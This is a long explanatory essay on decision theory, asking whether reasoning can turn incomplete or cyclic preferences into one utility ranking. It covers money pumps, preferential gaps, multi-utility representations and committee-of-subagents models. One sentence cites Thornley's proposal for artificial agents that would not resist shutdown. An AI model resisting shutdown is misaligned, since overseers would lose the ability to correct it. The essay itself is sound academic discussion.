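# Whether reasoning can turn conflicting preferences into a single utility ordering

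## What an agent wants, how it reasons, and what a single ordering requires

In philosophy and economics, a preference is a comparative evaluation in which an agent, which may be a person or a group, favors one option over another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) contrasts preferences with terms such as "good" or "desired", which evaluate one thing at a time. Decision theorists usually assume that all of an agent's preferences fit into one ranking, from best to worst, and represent it with numbers called utilities.

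People's actual wants rarely form a single ranking. Someone may want a safe income and a life on the stage, or want to be both kind and honest, and find that she cannot have both. The dispute is over whether good reasoning would turn such wants into one ranking or whether some conflicts, perhaps including moral dilemmas, would remain after any amount of reasoning. Philosophers, economists and psychologists have proposed several procedures for resolving these conflicts. A person could look for trades that leave her worse off and change the preferences that led to them, correct choices that break a rule she accepts, weigh one value against another, describe her options more finely, commit herself to one side, or ask what she would want after ideal reflection. Judging any of these procedures requires knowing what conditions a single ranking must meet and how far reasoning could meet them.

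### Wants and the capacity to pursue them

What an agent wants differs from how well it reasons. Reasoning well includes forming accurate beliefs, foreseeing consequences, finding means to an end and noticing when two plans cannot both succeed. A strong chess player who wants to lose to her young nephew without his noticing uses the same skill she would use to win.

David Hume gave the classic account of how reasoning relates to wants in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). He held that a person can learn by reasoning what is true and what causes what, but not what to want in the end. In his most famous example, it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of one's finger. But a want may depend on a false belief, as when someone longs for a thing that does not exist, or she may choose means that will not bring about her end. Once she sees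 the mistake, she loses the want. So even on Hume's view, better information can remove some conflicts, and the hard cases are conflicts between wants that involve no mistake.

The same view appears in a 2024 discussion on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality. In the thread, listed on the forum's *Coherence Arguments* topic page, the user sunwillrise asked what arguments for consistent preferences prove. A contributor argued that preferences which leave some pairs of options unranked are no more a fault of reasoning than a preference for black cats over orange ones. On this argument, agents reason to fulfil their preferences, and reasoning gives them grounds to change those preferences only where an inconsistency would leave them worse off. An agent that never expects to face such a situation may sensibly keep its preferences as they are.

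The comparison with cats is imperfect, because a liking for black cats is one preference, whereas ranking every pair is a condition on all of an agent's preferences together. A Humean could accept every particular taste and still find fault with the pattern. But the argument correctly implies that anyone who thinks unranked pairs are irrational has to show what the agent loses by having them.

Other philosophers think that ends themselves are open to criticism. Immanuel Kant held that a rational will must reject some ends, and Derek Parfit argued that a man who does not care about pain he will feel on any future Tuesday is irrational, however cleverly he pursues his other aims.

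### What a single ranking requires

Preferences are complete when, for every pair of options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. They are transitive when an agent who ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, also ranks A at least as high as C. A utility function assigns each option a number so that the agent prefers options with higher numbers and is indifferent between options with equal numbers.

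Of any two numbers, either one is larger or they are equal, and the relation "at least as large as" is transitive. So an agent whose preferences match a utility function exactly must have complete and transitive preferences. Conversely, if an agent has complete and transitive preferences over finitely many options, numbering the options from the bottom up gives a utility function. Only the order of the numbers matters at this stage, so 3, 2, 1 and 900, 7, 0 represent the same preferences.

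Most choices don't require a ranking of every pair of options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a person choosing among five objects who prefers A to each of the others. She can take A without deciding how B compares with D.

The best-known theorem on the subject, published by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1947, concerns choices under risk, where the options are lotteries that yield various outcomes with known probabilities. Hara, Ok and Riella (2015), in *Coalitional Expected Multi-Utility Theory*, list four axioms behind it: completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence. Continuity rules out sudden jumps in the ranking. If two series of lotteries each approach a limit, and an agent ranks every lottery in the first series at least as high as its counterpart in the second, the agent must also rank the first limit at least as high as the second.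 Independence requires that an agent rank lottery p at least as high as lottery q if and only if they rank a mixture of p with any lottery r at least as high as a mixture of q with r in the same proportions.

An agent's preferences meet all four conditions if and only if there is a utility function u over outcomes such that the agent ranks p at least as high as q exactly when the expected utility of p is at least that of q. Expected utility is the sum of the outcomes' utilities, each multiplied by the probability of that outcome.

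Utility numbers can be derived from preferences between lotteries. Suppose someone likes tea best, cocoa next and coffee least, and we set the utility of tea at 1 and coffee at 0. We then offer her a choice between a certain cup of cocoa and a lottery on tea and coffee, and vary the chance of tea until she is indifferent. If that happens at 40 per cent, cocoa has a utility of 0.4. An even chance of tea or cocoa then has an expected utility of 0.7, so independence requires her to prefer it to a 65 per cent chance of tea with coffee otherwise. These numbers contain more information than a ranking, because we can freely choose only the zero and the unit of the scale.

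Careful questioning can extract a ranking only from someone who already has a break-even point to report. The theorem links a set of conditions on preferences to a numerical form, but it gives a person who breaks one of the conditions no method for coming to meet it. Von Neumann and Morgenstern knew that they were assuming a lot. *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (2018) quotes their request that readers accept "for the moment" an individual whose preferences are "all-embracing and complete". *Comparative Incompleteness* (Karni and Vierø, 2022) opens with a passage in which von Neumann and Morgenstern acknowledge that it may be more realistic to allow for someone who can say neither which of two things he prefers nor that they are equally desirable.

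Later writers have not always been so careful. *There are no coherence theorems*, a forum essay about arguments for the danger of AI, criticises writers who cite theorems of this family as proof that an agent must maximise expected utility or accept avoidable losses. It advises readers to look up what the theorems state.

### Clashes of value, cycles and gaps

"Conflicting preferences" can mean three different things. Often the conflict is between value dimensions, the respects in which someone judges options. Karni and Vierø describe a patient who must choose between a treatment expected to add 20 years of life at 70 per cent quality and another expected to add 15 years at 90 per cent. This conflict alone doesn't prevent the patient from ranking the treatments. A patient who multiplies years by quality gets 14 for the first treatment and 13.5 for the second, and so chooses the first. A patient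 who gives quality more weight may choose the second. Each can have complete and transitive preferences over all such treatments. Ranking becomes a problem when a patient has no rate of exchange between length and quality of life.

An agent with cyclic preferences has a preference between every two options, but no utility function can represent them. If she prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, the number assigned to A would have to be larger than itself. Whichever option she takes, she prefers another, and a trader could exploit this with a money pump, a series of trades that each look like an improvement to her but together leave her poorer.

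Preferences can form a cycle when different dimensions decide different comparisons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy borrows an example with three boxes of Christmas ornaments, each holding a red, a green and a blue ball. The buyer prefers box 1 to box 2 for its red ball, box 2 to box 3 for its green ball and box 3 to box 1 for its blue ball, and in each comparison she finds the other two colours equally attractive. Each preference looks sensible, but her indifference isn't transitive even within a single colour. She prefers the red ball in box 1 to the one in box 2, yet finds the red ball in box 3 as good as either. The cycle might disappear if she could tell the balls apart better, and the entry allows that such patterns may come from limits of knowledge or discrimination that an ideally rational agent would not have.

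A preferential gap is a lack of preference that people easily mistake for indifference. We can tell the two apart by slightly improving one option. *The Shutdown Problem*, Thornley's proposal for artificial agents that would not resist shutdown, applies this test to a choice between careers as an accountant and as a clown. Suppose, for illustration, that someone has no preference between accountancy at $70,000 and clowning at $50,000, but prefers accountancy at $70,001 to accountancy at $70,000. If she were indifferent between the original two options, transitivity would require her to prefer the better-paid accountancy to clowning. Thornley thinks she would probably still have no preference between them. The same is true if the clown's salary rises by a dollar, or if either salary falls by a dollar. If her lack of preference remains after even one of these changes, she has a preferential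 gap.

Karni and Vierø use the same idea in a general definition of indifference. An agent is indifferent between two options only if every option she prefers to one is also an option she prefers to the other. She prefers accountancy at $70,001 to the old accountancy post but not to the circus, so she is not indifferent between the old post and the circus.

Someone may lack a preference between two options because the difference is too small to notice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a thousand cups of coffee, each with one more grain of sugar than the last. The drinker clearly prefers the first cup to the last, but has no preference between neighbouring cups because nobody can taste the difference. The career case does not depend on a sum as small as a dollar. If the accountant's salary rose by $1,000, she would notice and be glad of it, but she might be as undecided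 as before. A large enough raise would lead her to choose accounting, though the range of salaries over which she stays undecided can be wide.

A defender of completeness could also say that the person has a full ranking and reports it with random error. *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* responds that stated preferences also shift systematically with the presentation of the options. This is evidence against purely random error, but it does not quite show that the ranking is incomplete, since someone might have a different complete ranking under each presentation. More direct evidence comes from an experiment by Cettolin and Riedl (2019), which Karni and Vierø summarise. Subjects chose between a bet and a series of lotteries with the same payoffs and varying chances of winning, and each time they could take a fifty-fifty mixture of the two instead. About half of them took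 the mixture repeatedly but sometimes refused to pay to keep it. Indifference would explain this at the one chance of winning where a subject values the bet and the lottery equally, but it is unlikely to explain it over a range of chances.

Cycles and gaps in preferences can occur together. *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) finds both in the same choice data and points out that the usual theories give up either completeness or transitivity, but not both.

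### What remains of utility when preferences have gaps

Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, developed a theory parallel to von Neumann and Morgenstern's but without completeness. He regarded completeness as perhaps the most doubtful of the axioms and found it "hard to accept even from the normative viewpoint", that is, as a standard for how people ought to choose. In his example, which uses the same three drinks, a person prefers cocoa to a lottery with a 75 per cent chance of coffee and a 25 per cent chance of tea. With those chances reversed, she prefers the lottery. She is unwilling to name the break-even point any more precisely, and Aumann asked whether it would be rational to force her to. A participant in the LessWrong thread objected that Aumann was arguing for a better description of people and firms, not of ideal reasoning. Aumann's remark about the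 normative viewpoint shows that this misreads him, though it does not prove him right.

Aumann found that a utility function still exists, in a weaker sense. If the agent prefers p to q, then p has the higher expected utility, and if she is indifferent, the two are equal. But p can have the higher expected utility without her preferring it. With tea kept at 1 and coffee at 0, cocoa can take any value strictly between 0.25 and 0.75. Cocoa scores above a 40 per cent chance of tea if its value is 0.5, and below it if its value is 0.3. She has no preference between the two options, and both values are consistent with every preference she does have. The function is therefore not unique, even after a zero and a unit have been chosen.

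Aumann (1964) later corrected one of his theorems, which was false as stated. It holds if a finite number of linear functions define the preferences, or under a stronger form of one of his assumptions.

*Scalarization Methods and Expected Multi-Utility Representations* (Evren 2012) explains that a single function of Aumann's kind is useful in practice because maximising it always selects a maximal option, meaning one to which the agent prefers no other available option. But the function also ranks every pair of options that the agent leaves unranked, and its values alone don't show which rankings are hers.

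Later theorists therefore used a set of utility functions rather than a single one. Hara and colleagues state the central result, which Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok proved in 2004. If preferences over lotteries meet every von Neumann-Morgenstern condition except completeness, then (given a technical restriction on the outcomes) there is a set of utility functions such that the agent ranks lottery p at least as high as lottery q exactly when every function in the set gives p at least as high an expected utility as q. The agent leaves a pair of lotteries unranked when the functions order them differently. For the drinks, two functions are enough, one that gives cocoa a utility of 0.25 and one that gives it 0.75.

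| Option | Expected utility, cocoa at 0.25 | Expected utility, cocoa at 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Cocoa for certain | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Even chance of tea or coffee | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 50% cocoa, 20% tea, 30% coffee | 0.325 | 0.575 |

No row is at least as high as another in both columns, so all three options are maximal. They are not equally good. If the chance of tea in the even lottery rises to 60 per cent, the lottery scores 0.60 in both columns, which is better than before but still neither above nor below cocoa. With a single utility function, optimising means finding the option with the highest number. Here the agent can discard any option that another beats, but her preferences don't determine a choice among those that remain.

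For any value of cocoa from 0.25 to 0.75, either cocoa or the even lottery scores higher than the three-way mixture in the last row. A coin toss between those two would score 0.375 and 0.625, beating the mixture in both columns. Evren allows for preferences like these, and his stricter test of rational choice excludes the option that a coin toss would beat. So the number of options open to a reasonable agent can depend on whether she may randomise.

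Evren also warns that some functions in such a set may score two options equally when the agent strictly prefers one. For example, the function with cocoa at 0.25 gives cocoa the same score as a 25 per cent chance of tea, although she prefers the cocoa, so anyone who maximised that function alone could end up with the worse option. Gorno (2017), in *A strict expected multi-utility theorem*, proved that one can choose the set so that every function is of Aumann's kind. In the drinks example, it is enough to replace the two end values with all the values strictly between them.

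Hara and colleagues model a person as several "rational selves", each with a complete ranking, who prefers one lottery to another only when all her selves agree. Hara and colleagues also consider a looser rule on which one self's approval is enough. This rule makes her preferences complete but not transitive. For example, she is indifferent between cocoa and a 50 per cent chance of tea, and between cocoa and a 60 per cent chance of tea, yet she prefers the 60 per cent chance to the 50. Treating every gap in her preferences as indifference therefore does not produce a single ranking.

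The width of a gap roughly indicates how much is left for reasoning to settle. Karni and Vierø propose a measure of this sort for lotteries over money, the spread between the lowest and highest sure sums that the agent neither prefers to the lottery nor ranks below it. For the cocoa drinker, the corresponding spread is 0.5, and completeness would require it to be zero.

Whether she could reduce the gap to zero by thinking depends on why it exists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes three possibilities. She may have a break-even point that she has not yet discovered, which introspection or another sip will reveal. It may be genuinely open which of several numbers she will settle on, so that settling on one will partly create her ranking. Or no resolution may be available, because she cannot compare the advantages of the two options in common terms. The entry's examples are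 the death of two acquaintances against the death of a friend, and the destruction of the pyramids at Giza against the extinction of the giant panda. The small-improvement test gives the same result in all three cases, so it can reveal a gap but not whether further thought would close it.

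## Whether avoiding losses forces an agent to rank everything

Money-pump arguments try to show that leaving some options unranked exposes a person to avoidable losses, which would give her a reason to rank them. Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) sets a strict standard for such arguments. The person must be rational apart from the preferences being criticized and know in advance every offer she will get, yet still end up paying for something she could have kept for free. Gustafsson thinks that such arguments succeed for completeness, transitivity and independence, and come close for continuity. If he is right, only someone whose preferences fit a single utility function is safe from pointless losses.

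### A cycle of three contracts

Gustafsson's opening example takes place in 1955. A university has offered a candidate a full professorship at $5,000 (contract A). The dean could instead offer her an associate professorship at $5,500 (B) or an assistant professorship at $6,000 (C). She prefers A to B and B to C, since in each case the better title means only slightly less money, but she prefers C to A, since C pays much more. She therefore pays the dean $20 to replace A with C, another $20 to replace C with B, and another $20 to replace B with A. She now has contract A again and $60 less, and the dean can repeat the same trades.

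A candidate who knew which trades were coming would refuse to swap C for B. She could foresee that once she held B, she would pay to return to A, her original contract, and would have lost $60 in total. She would rather keep C, having lost only $20, because she prefers C to A even after paying for it.

Gustafsson therefore rearranges the offers. The dean first asks for $20 to let her keep contract A with no further offers. If she refuses, he will offer to swap A for B, and if she refuses again, to swap A for C. She can keep A for nothing by refusing all three offers. But she knows that she would accept the last one, because she prefers C to A. At the second offer she would therefore be choosing between B and C, and would take B. So at the first offer she is choosing between B and A less $20. She prefers A even after paying $20, so she pays the dean. Looking ahead does not protect her, because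 each step follows from her preferences.

The loss gives her a reason to change her preferences, but not to drop any particular one. If she reverses her preference for C over A, she ranks the contracts A, B, C. If she reverses A over B, the ranking is B, C, A, and if she reverses B over C, it is C, A, B. The dean can't exploit her under any of these rankings, so she needs another reason to choose among them. She might reason that if one step in rank is always worth more than $500 to her, two steps are worth more than $1,000, and her preference for C over A was the mistake. Or she might notice that an extra $1,000 would pay for a house while $500 would not, and conclude that she is surest of her preference for C over A.

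Katja Grace, who works on forecasting AI, doubts that the loss gives the agent even this much reason to change. To an outsider, the candidate in the original story has paid $60 for nothing, but by her own preferences she has made three exchanges, each worth more to her than its price. Grace asks why the agent should change because of the loss and ignore the gains.

Grace then argues that a small inconsistency can spread. Suppose someone is indifferent between an apple and $1 and also between an apple and $2. This person would accept trading $2 for an apple and then the apple for $1, and so implicitly values $1 and $2 equally. If a loaf of bread is worth $2 to them, it is worth both one apple and two. Grace compares this with logic, where every statement follows from a contradiction. An agent who can justify any valuation can justify becoming either more or less coherent. Grace leaves open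 whether an inconsistency could stay confined to one part of an agent's preferences. She also observes that people seem to grow more coherent over time and asks why.

One explanation is that people trust some of their preferences more than others. The candidate prefers A less $20 to B, B to C, and C to A, and together these preferences place A less $20 above A. But each of them requires her to weigh money against rank, whereas comparing A directly with A less $20 does not, because the two differ only in the $20. It therefore makes sense for her to trust the direct comparison. However, this judgement about which preferences are reliable is an undefended premise of the money pump argument. A market or a designer that penalised losses would also remove cyclic preferences, whether or not the agents saw anything wrong with them, but the agents would not have reasoned their way to consistency.

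*Math for AI safety* (2026), which invites mathematicians to work in the field, still offers the cycle and the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem as reasons to expect agents to behave like utility maximisers. The cycle alone is not enough, because preferences can be intransitive without being cyclic. For example, someone may prefer A to B and B to C but have no preference between A and C. If she is indifferent between A and C, a trader can still take her money. Starting with C, she pays a dollar for B and another dollar for A, then trades A for C plus one cent, because any slight improvement breaks indifference. If she instead has a preferential gap between A and C, she may refuse that last trade even with the extra cent. Gustafsson also assumes that he has already established completeness when he argues for transitivity and the usual forms of independence. The case for a single utility function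 therefore depends on whether preferential gaps cause losses.

### Trading across a gap

Suppose the person who has no preference between accountancy at $70,000 and clowning at $50,000 would still have none if either salary changed by a few thousand dollars. She gives up the accountancy post for the circus, then gives up the circus for an accountancy post at $69,000. Neither swap went against her preferences, but she now earns $1,000 less than in her original job.

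Unlike the candidate, she had no preference that required her to make either swap. She might have stayed at the circus, and then she would have had nothing to regret and whoever made the offers would have gained nothing. Gustafsson agrees that this scheme is a poor way to exploit her, but he uses it as the first stage of a better one.

Suppose that she makes both swaps. By Gustafsson's main assumption, it is irrational to pay knowingly for what one could have kept for free, so if her beliefs and preferences are in order, one of her choices must be at fault. He argues that it can't be the choice to leave the circus, because by then the $70,000 post was no longer available, and she had no preference between the circus and the $69,000 post. Her mistake was therefore to leave the $70,000 post. Since the rationality of a choice cannot depend on what she does afterwards, leaving that post was a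 mistake even if she then stays at the circus. Gustafsson derives the cautious rule that she should not give up an option if she might then end up with a worse version of it, unless she could also then get something she prefers to the original.

A cautious person is safe from the simple scheme, but Gustafsson has designed another for her. In it, she holds the accountancy post at $70,000 and knows she will get the following four offers in order. The offers stop if she accepts one, and she keeps her post if she refuses them all.

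| Offer | If she accepts | What she expects if she refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Accountancy at $69,000 | Accountancy at $68,000 or the circus at $50,000 |
| 2 | Accountancy at $68,000 | The circus at $50,000 |
| 3 | The circus at $50,000 | Accountancy at $70,000 or the circus at $49,000 |
| 4 | The circus at $49,000 | Accountancy at $70,000 |

She works backwards from the bottom row. At the last offer she has no preference between the options and might choose either. So if she refused the circus at $50,000, she might end up there at $49,000, and she could not end up with anything she prefers to the circus at $50,000. Being cautious, she would therefore accept it. This makes offer 2 a choice between accountancy at $68,000 and the circus at $50,000, and again she might choose either. Refusing the first offer could thus leave her with accountancy at $68,000, and could not lead to anything she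 prefers to accountancy at $69,000. So she accepts a pay cut of $1,000, although she could have kept her salary by refusing four times.

Gustafsson's argument needs several more assumptions. One is that gaps are symmetrical, so if her gap remains after a pay cut for accountants, it also remains after one for clowns. Another is that preferences are irrational if they would force someone into irrationality in any possible situation, even one she will never face, because being rational should not be a matter of luck. So he does not claim that gaps are likely to cost anyone money.

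Gustafsson's conclusion requires complete preferences, but for these a person needs only a method that would rank any two options if she compared them. She doesn't need to have ranked every pair already. Gustafsson compares her to a pocket calculator, which can work out any sum someone enters without storing a list of sums. The accountant-clown lacks such a method, because when she compares her two careers she still finds neither at least as good as the other.

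The most criticized assumption is that what she may rationally choose depends only on the options still open to her. Gustafsson calls this decision-tree separability, and it rules out giving the $70,000 post any weight once she has left it.

### Keeping track of what one has turned down

Thornley, who wrote *There are no coherence theorems*, thinks that an agent with gaps in its preferences can avoid these losses by taking the past into account. He first argues that no existing theorem rules this out. The complete class theorem, for instance, links policies that no other policy beats in every respect with policies that maximise expected utility, but it applies only to agents whose preferences are already complete and transitive. One critic replied that he would swap any two unranked goods in whichever direction kept the money pump going, since an agent with no preference between them wouldn't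 object. But an agent can lack a preference between two goods and still have a rule about which swaps to accept.

Thornley's rule is never to choose an option if one has already turned down something one strictly prefers to it. Under this rule, the accountant could leave her $70,000 post to join the circus. She would then refuse the $69,000 post, because she prefers the one she gave up, but she could accept one at $71,000.

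The rule also protects her in Gustafsson's longer scheme. She will have turned down the circus job at $50,000 before she is offered it at $49,000, so she will refuse the lower offer and keep her $70,000. Having refused accountancy at $69,000, she will not accept it at $68,000 either. So if she turns down the opening offer, she will end up with accountancy at $70,000 or the circus at $50,000. Neither is worse than accountancy at $69,000 and one is better, so the caution that led her to accept the pay cut now leads her to refuse it.

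Thornley argues that the rule never makes an agent act against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows what trades are coming and it can reason backwards from them. Suppose the agent prefers A to B, and gives up A for a choice between B and C. The rule then forbids B, so the agent must take C. This would go against its preferences only if it preferred B to C. But then, by transitivity, it would also prefer A to C. Both options would be worse than A, so the agent would have kept A if it had foreseen the choice. If it could not foresee the offers, Thornley would blame the loss on ignorance, not on the agent's preferences.

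Gustafsson discusses a policy of this kind, which he calls the conservative approach, where a person sticks to her plan unless she prefers to abandon it. He grants that if rationality required this, his argument for completeness would fail. But he sees nothing irrational in abandoning the plan, because when the clown hears about the $69,000 post, the $70,000 post is no longer on offer, and she no longer has whatever reason she had for keeping to the plan.

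He may be right that she could take the $69,000 post without being irrational at that moment. But she can avoid the loss by refusing it, and this doesn't go against any of her preferences, because she does not prefer the $69,000 post to the circus. The candidate in the dean's office could also resolve to refuse every offer, but she would then have to turn down contract C while preferring it to A. So to avoid losses, a person with cyclic preferences has to change them or act against them, while a person with gaps in her preferences does not.

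Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, turned this reply into a set of theorems. He calls an agent unexploitable if its preferences never compel it to take a sure loss, and opportunistic if it never takes a sure loss or passes up a sure gain even when its preferences would allow it to. The accountant who ended up with a lower salary after a spell in the circus was unexploitable but not opportunistic. Under Petersen's rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, an agent considers the plans that are acceptable to it now and picks any that none of the others beat at an earlier stage.

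Petersen does not need to assume transitivity. *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* (Bradley 2015) argues that rationality requires only a weaker condition, Suzumura consistency, which forbids any circle of options in which the agent ranks each at least as high as the next and strictly prefers one of them to the next. Petersen proves that agents who meet this condition and follow his rule are both unexploitable and opportunistic. The proof covers agents who choose their favourite plan afresh at every step, as long as the chances of events don't depend on what the agent intends to do after them. For agents who reason backwards from the final choice, he can drop that restriction. The choice of rule matters, because Petersen also shows that backward reasoning with Bradley's own rule, which ignores the past, does not guarantee the same safety.

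### Whether she now behaves as if she had a ranking

Once she has joined the circus, the former accountant refuses every accountancy post below $70,000. Someone who had watched her only since then might conclude that she prefers clowning. Suppose a firm unexpectedly offers her $70,500. Thornley's rule lets her accept or refuse, but if she refuses, she may not later accept an accountancy post below $70,500. Each unexpected offer she refuses raises this minimum, so she might seem to be gradually setting a price on life at the circus. A participant in the forum discussion of Thornley's proposal raised this worry, suggesting that such an agent does complete its preferences, but lazily.

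Petersen calls this the trammelling concern and treats foreseen and unforeseen options separately. He thinks the appearance of a ranking is harmless when the agent knows which options might come up. He imagines a hungry and thirsty mule that cannot compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water, which are equally far away in different directions. Once the mule sets off towards the hay, we can predict that it will eat the hay, but it could just as well have set off towards the water. Similarly, the clown's refusal of $69,000 is the last part of a plan, and she had other acceptable plans. She might have accepted $69,000 if she had never held the $70,000 post, whereas a person who really preferred clowning would refuse it in either case.

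The agent's initial plans do not cover options it had never considered, and Petersen accepts that some of its gaps may in effect close when such options appear. On his account, no gaps close if no new options appear. If new ones do appear, the number of options that the agent cannot compare with one another permanently limits how far this process can go, and some sets of options stay unranked however many choices the agent makes.

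A critic might say that Petersen has only moved the completion of the agent's preferences to the beginning, since the agent picks a plan at the start and from then on acts like one with a full ranking. The critic would be partly right. When outcomes are certain, an observer can always find some complete ranking on which the outcome that an agent of Petersen's kind reaches was the best available. But the observer has to know the outcome first, and a second agent with exactly the same preferences might have chosen differently. Although this hardly matters for predicting one agent partway through one plan, it matters a great deal to whether reasoning can turn conflicting wants into a ranking, because nothing in the agent's reasoning led her to that plan instead of another.

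The way researchers ask about preferences can also make people appear to have a ranking. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) criticises the data that developers use to align AI systems with human values, because the people who supply it must always pick one of two alternatives, even when they cannot compare them. Someone who then picks arbitrarily will seem to be making mistakes about a ranking she does not have.

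### A committee whose members hold vetoes

The argument so far concerns sure losses, but John Wentworth and David Lorell have argued that gaps also harm an agent by leading it to miss improvements. Wentworth had earlier taken the opposite view. *Why Subagents?* describes an agent with gaps as a committee of subagents, each with its own utility function and a veto over any change. The committee corresponds to the set of utility functions from the previous section, and the veto adds the rule that the agent stays where it is unless every subagent prefers the change. Wentworth had financial markets in mind, where traders accept only exchanges that suit them and nobody can pump money out of the market as a whole, although the market has no utility function of its own.

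His colleague Nate Soares persuaded him that he was wrong, and Soares has published some of their exchanges as *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets*. Wentworth and Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, set out the revised view with an example in which they share a pizza. Their utilities for the toppings are as follows.

| Topping | John | David |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
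| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |

Two people have a pizza and get three chances to exchange it for one with a random topping. They accept only if both prefer the new pizza. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but they have no joint preference between anchovy and either of the other toppings.

Before the offers begin, John and David could sign a contract in which John gives up his veto on moving from mushroom to anchovy and David gives up his on moving from anchovy to pepperoni. The committee then has a full ranking, with sausage first, followed by pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom and cheese. If offers of pepperoni are much more common than offers of anchovy, this could be a bad deal for David, because he would often lose anchovy pizzas. Wentworth and Lorell therefore randomize whether each member gives up his veto, choosing probabilities that leave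 the overall chance of anchovy unchanged. The contract then only replaces some mushroom pizzas with pepperoni ones, which both men prefer.

Suppose they start with cheese and each offer is equally likely to be any of the five toppings. The chance of anchovy stays the same if John always gives up his veto and David gives up his with probability 7/9. The next table compares the original vetoes with this contract and with a simpler one in which both men always give up their vetoes. The last two columns show each man's expected utility.

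| Arrangement | Mushroom | Anchovy | Pepperoni | John | David |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep their vetoes | 10.4% | 16.8% | 23.2% | 3.024 | 3.024 |
| Randomised contract | 5.6% | 16.8% | 28.0% | 3.072 | 3.072 |
| Both always give way | 5.6% | 15.2% | 29.6% | 3.104 | 3.056 |

In every row they have a 48.8 per cent chance of sausage and a 0.8 per cent chance of being left with cheese. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that a system with gaps like these has an incentive to complete its preferences, and that only a system that maximises a utility function has nothing to gain from such a contract. The conclusion applies to a single person as well as a committee, because a person with these gaps would also prefer a lottery that gave her pepperoni in place of mushroom and was otherwise the same.

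Thornley objected that the gain comes from removing a short-sighted rule, not from completing the preferences. Each member vetoes any topping he likes less than the current one, without considering what it could later be exchanged for. Suppose they have a mushroom pizza and know they can exchange it for anchovy, then anchovy for pepperoni. John vetoes the first exchange, so they are stuck with mushroom. Thornley proposes that they compare whole sequences of trades and reject a sequence only if another is at least as good for every member and better for at least one. Staying with mushroom gives John 2 and David 1, while going on to pepperoni gives them 3 and 2, so they reject mushroom. Stopping at anchovy gives them 1 and 3, and they don't reject it because David likes pepperoni less. They may therefore stop at anchovy or go on to pepperoni, and the gap between the two remains.

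Wentworth answered that looking ahead isn't enough unless the committee knows which trades are coming. In the example with random offers, John can't be sure that pepperoni will turn up after he has agreed to anchovy. But a committee that knows the odds can choose one policy that covers every series of offers it might get, and Petersen's results cover this kind of uncertainty. The committee would reject the original vetoes, because the table shows two policies that both members prefer to them.

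If the members may randomise, any policy that no other policy beats for both of them maximises some weighted sum of their utilities, a result closely related to Harsanyi's theorem about combining preferences. This partly supports Wentworth and Lorell, because a far-sighted committee would act as if it had a single utility function. But it could choose among many such functions. Both contracts in the table are unbeaten, and David does better under the randomised one while John does better when both always give way. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that the members still face a bargaining problem. Like the candidate with her three contracts, the committee has a reason to leave its present position, but its shared preferences alone give it no reason to prefer one unbeaten contract to another.

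Wentworth and Lorell concede that their members are inconsistent, since they ignore the future when they trade but sign contracts entirely for its sake. They suggest that the argument fits cases where a designer, or evolution, completes a short-sighted agent's preferences in advance. Thornley agrees, but notes that this is not the claim that money pumps are supposed to support. A short-sighted agent does not know which improvements it has missed, so it has no reason to change. A far-sighted agent can avoid missing them without deciding in advance how it ranks anchovy against pepperoni.

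The contract also requires John and David to agree on how likely each offer is. If they disagree, there may be no pair of probabilities that both find attractive, though Wentworth and Lorell think John and David might then gain by betting against each other.

### Gambles between options she cannot compare

An agent who avoids sure losses may still face awkward choices about risk. Suppose a coin toss has decided which of two envelopes holds the accountancy contract at $70,000 and which holds the circus contract at $50,000. Someone then adds $1,000 to the salary in the left envelope without looking inside. The left envelope now offers an even chance of accountancy at $71,000 or the circus at $51,000, and the right one offers an even chance of the same jobs at their original salaries. It seems obvious that the agent should take the left envelope. But however the coin landed, she has no preference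 between the two contracts in the envelopes. If the left envelope holds accountancy at $71,000, for example, the right one holds the circus at $50,000.

*Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* defends the obvious answer, that she must prefer a gamble that gives her the same chances of outcomes she likes better. Knowing that the right envelope would never leave her with something she likes less does not justify choosing it. A person can follow this rule and keep the gaps in her preferences, but she must accept that she may be required to choose the left envelope even though she would not be required to choose its contents over those of the right one.

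*Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) proves that if preferences have gaps over a rich enough range of options, they cannot satisfy both independence and Negative Dominance. Negative Dominance requires that someone who prefers one lottery to another also prefers some outcome of the first to some outcome of the second. Anyone with complete preferences who maximises expected utility meets this condition, because a lottery with higher average utility must contain at least one outcome better than some outcome of the other.

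The conflict arises if she can also work as a bookkeeper for the circus. Suppose one of her utility functions gives accountancy 3, clowning 0 and the bookkeeping job 2, while the other gives them 0, 3 and 2. She has no preference between any two of these jobs. A coin toss between accountancy and clowning has an expected utility of 1.5 on both functions, so the theory that represents her by a set of functions, which satisfies independence, implies that she prefers the bookkeeping job to the toss. She might pay to avoid the toss. But once the coin had landed, she would not prefer the bookkeeping job to whichever career she had got.

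She could give up Negative Dominance and accept that a compromise can be better than a gamble on two extremes without being better than either extreme. Or she could give up independence and leave the bookkeeping job and the coin toss unranked too. Gustafsson's money pump for independence would not work against her then. It works directly against someone whose preference between two options reverses when she mixes each with the same third option, but if mixing just leaves the two unranked, he has to appeal to completeness again.

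## What people do when shown that their choices break a rule they accept

People often accept a general rule about how to choose and then make choices that break it. When they notice the conflict, they can change the choices, drop the rule or keep both. This process doesn't require a trader or a threat of loss, because the person supplies both the rule and the choices and decides which to correct.

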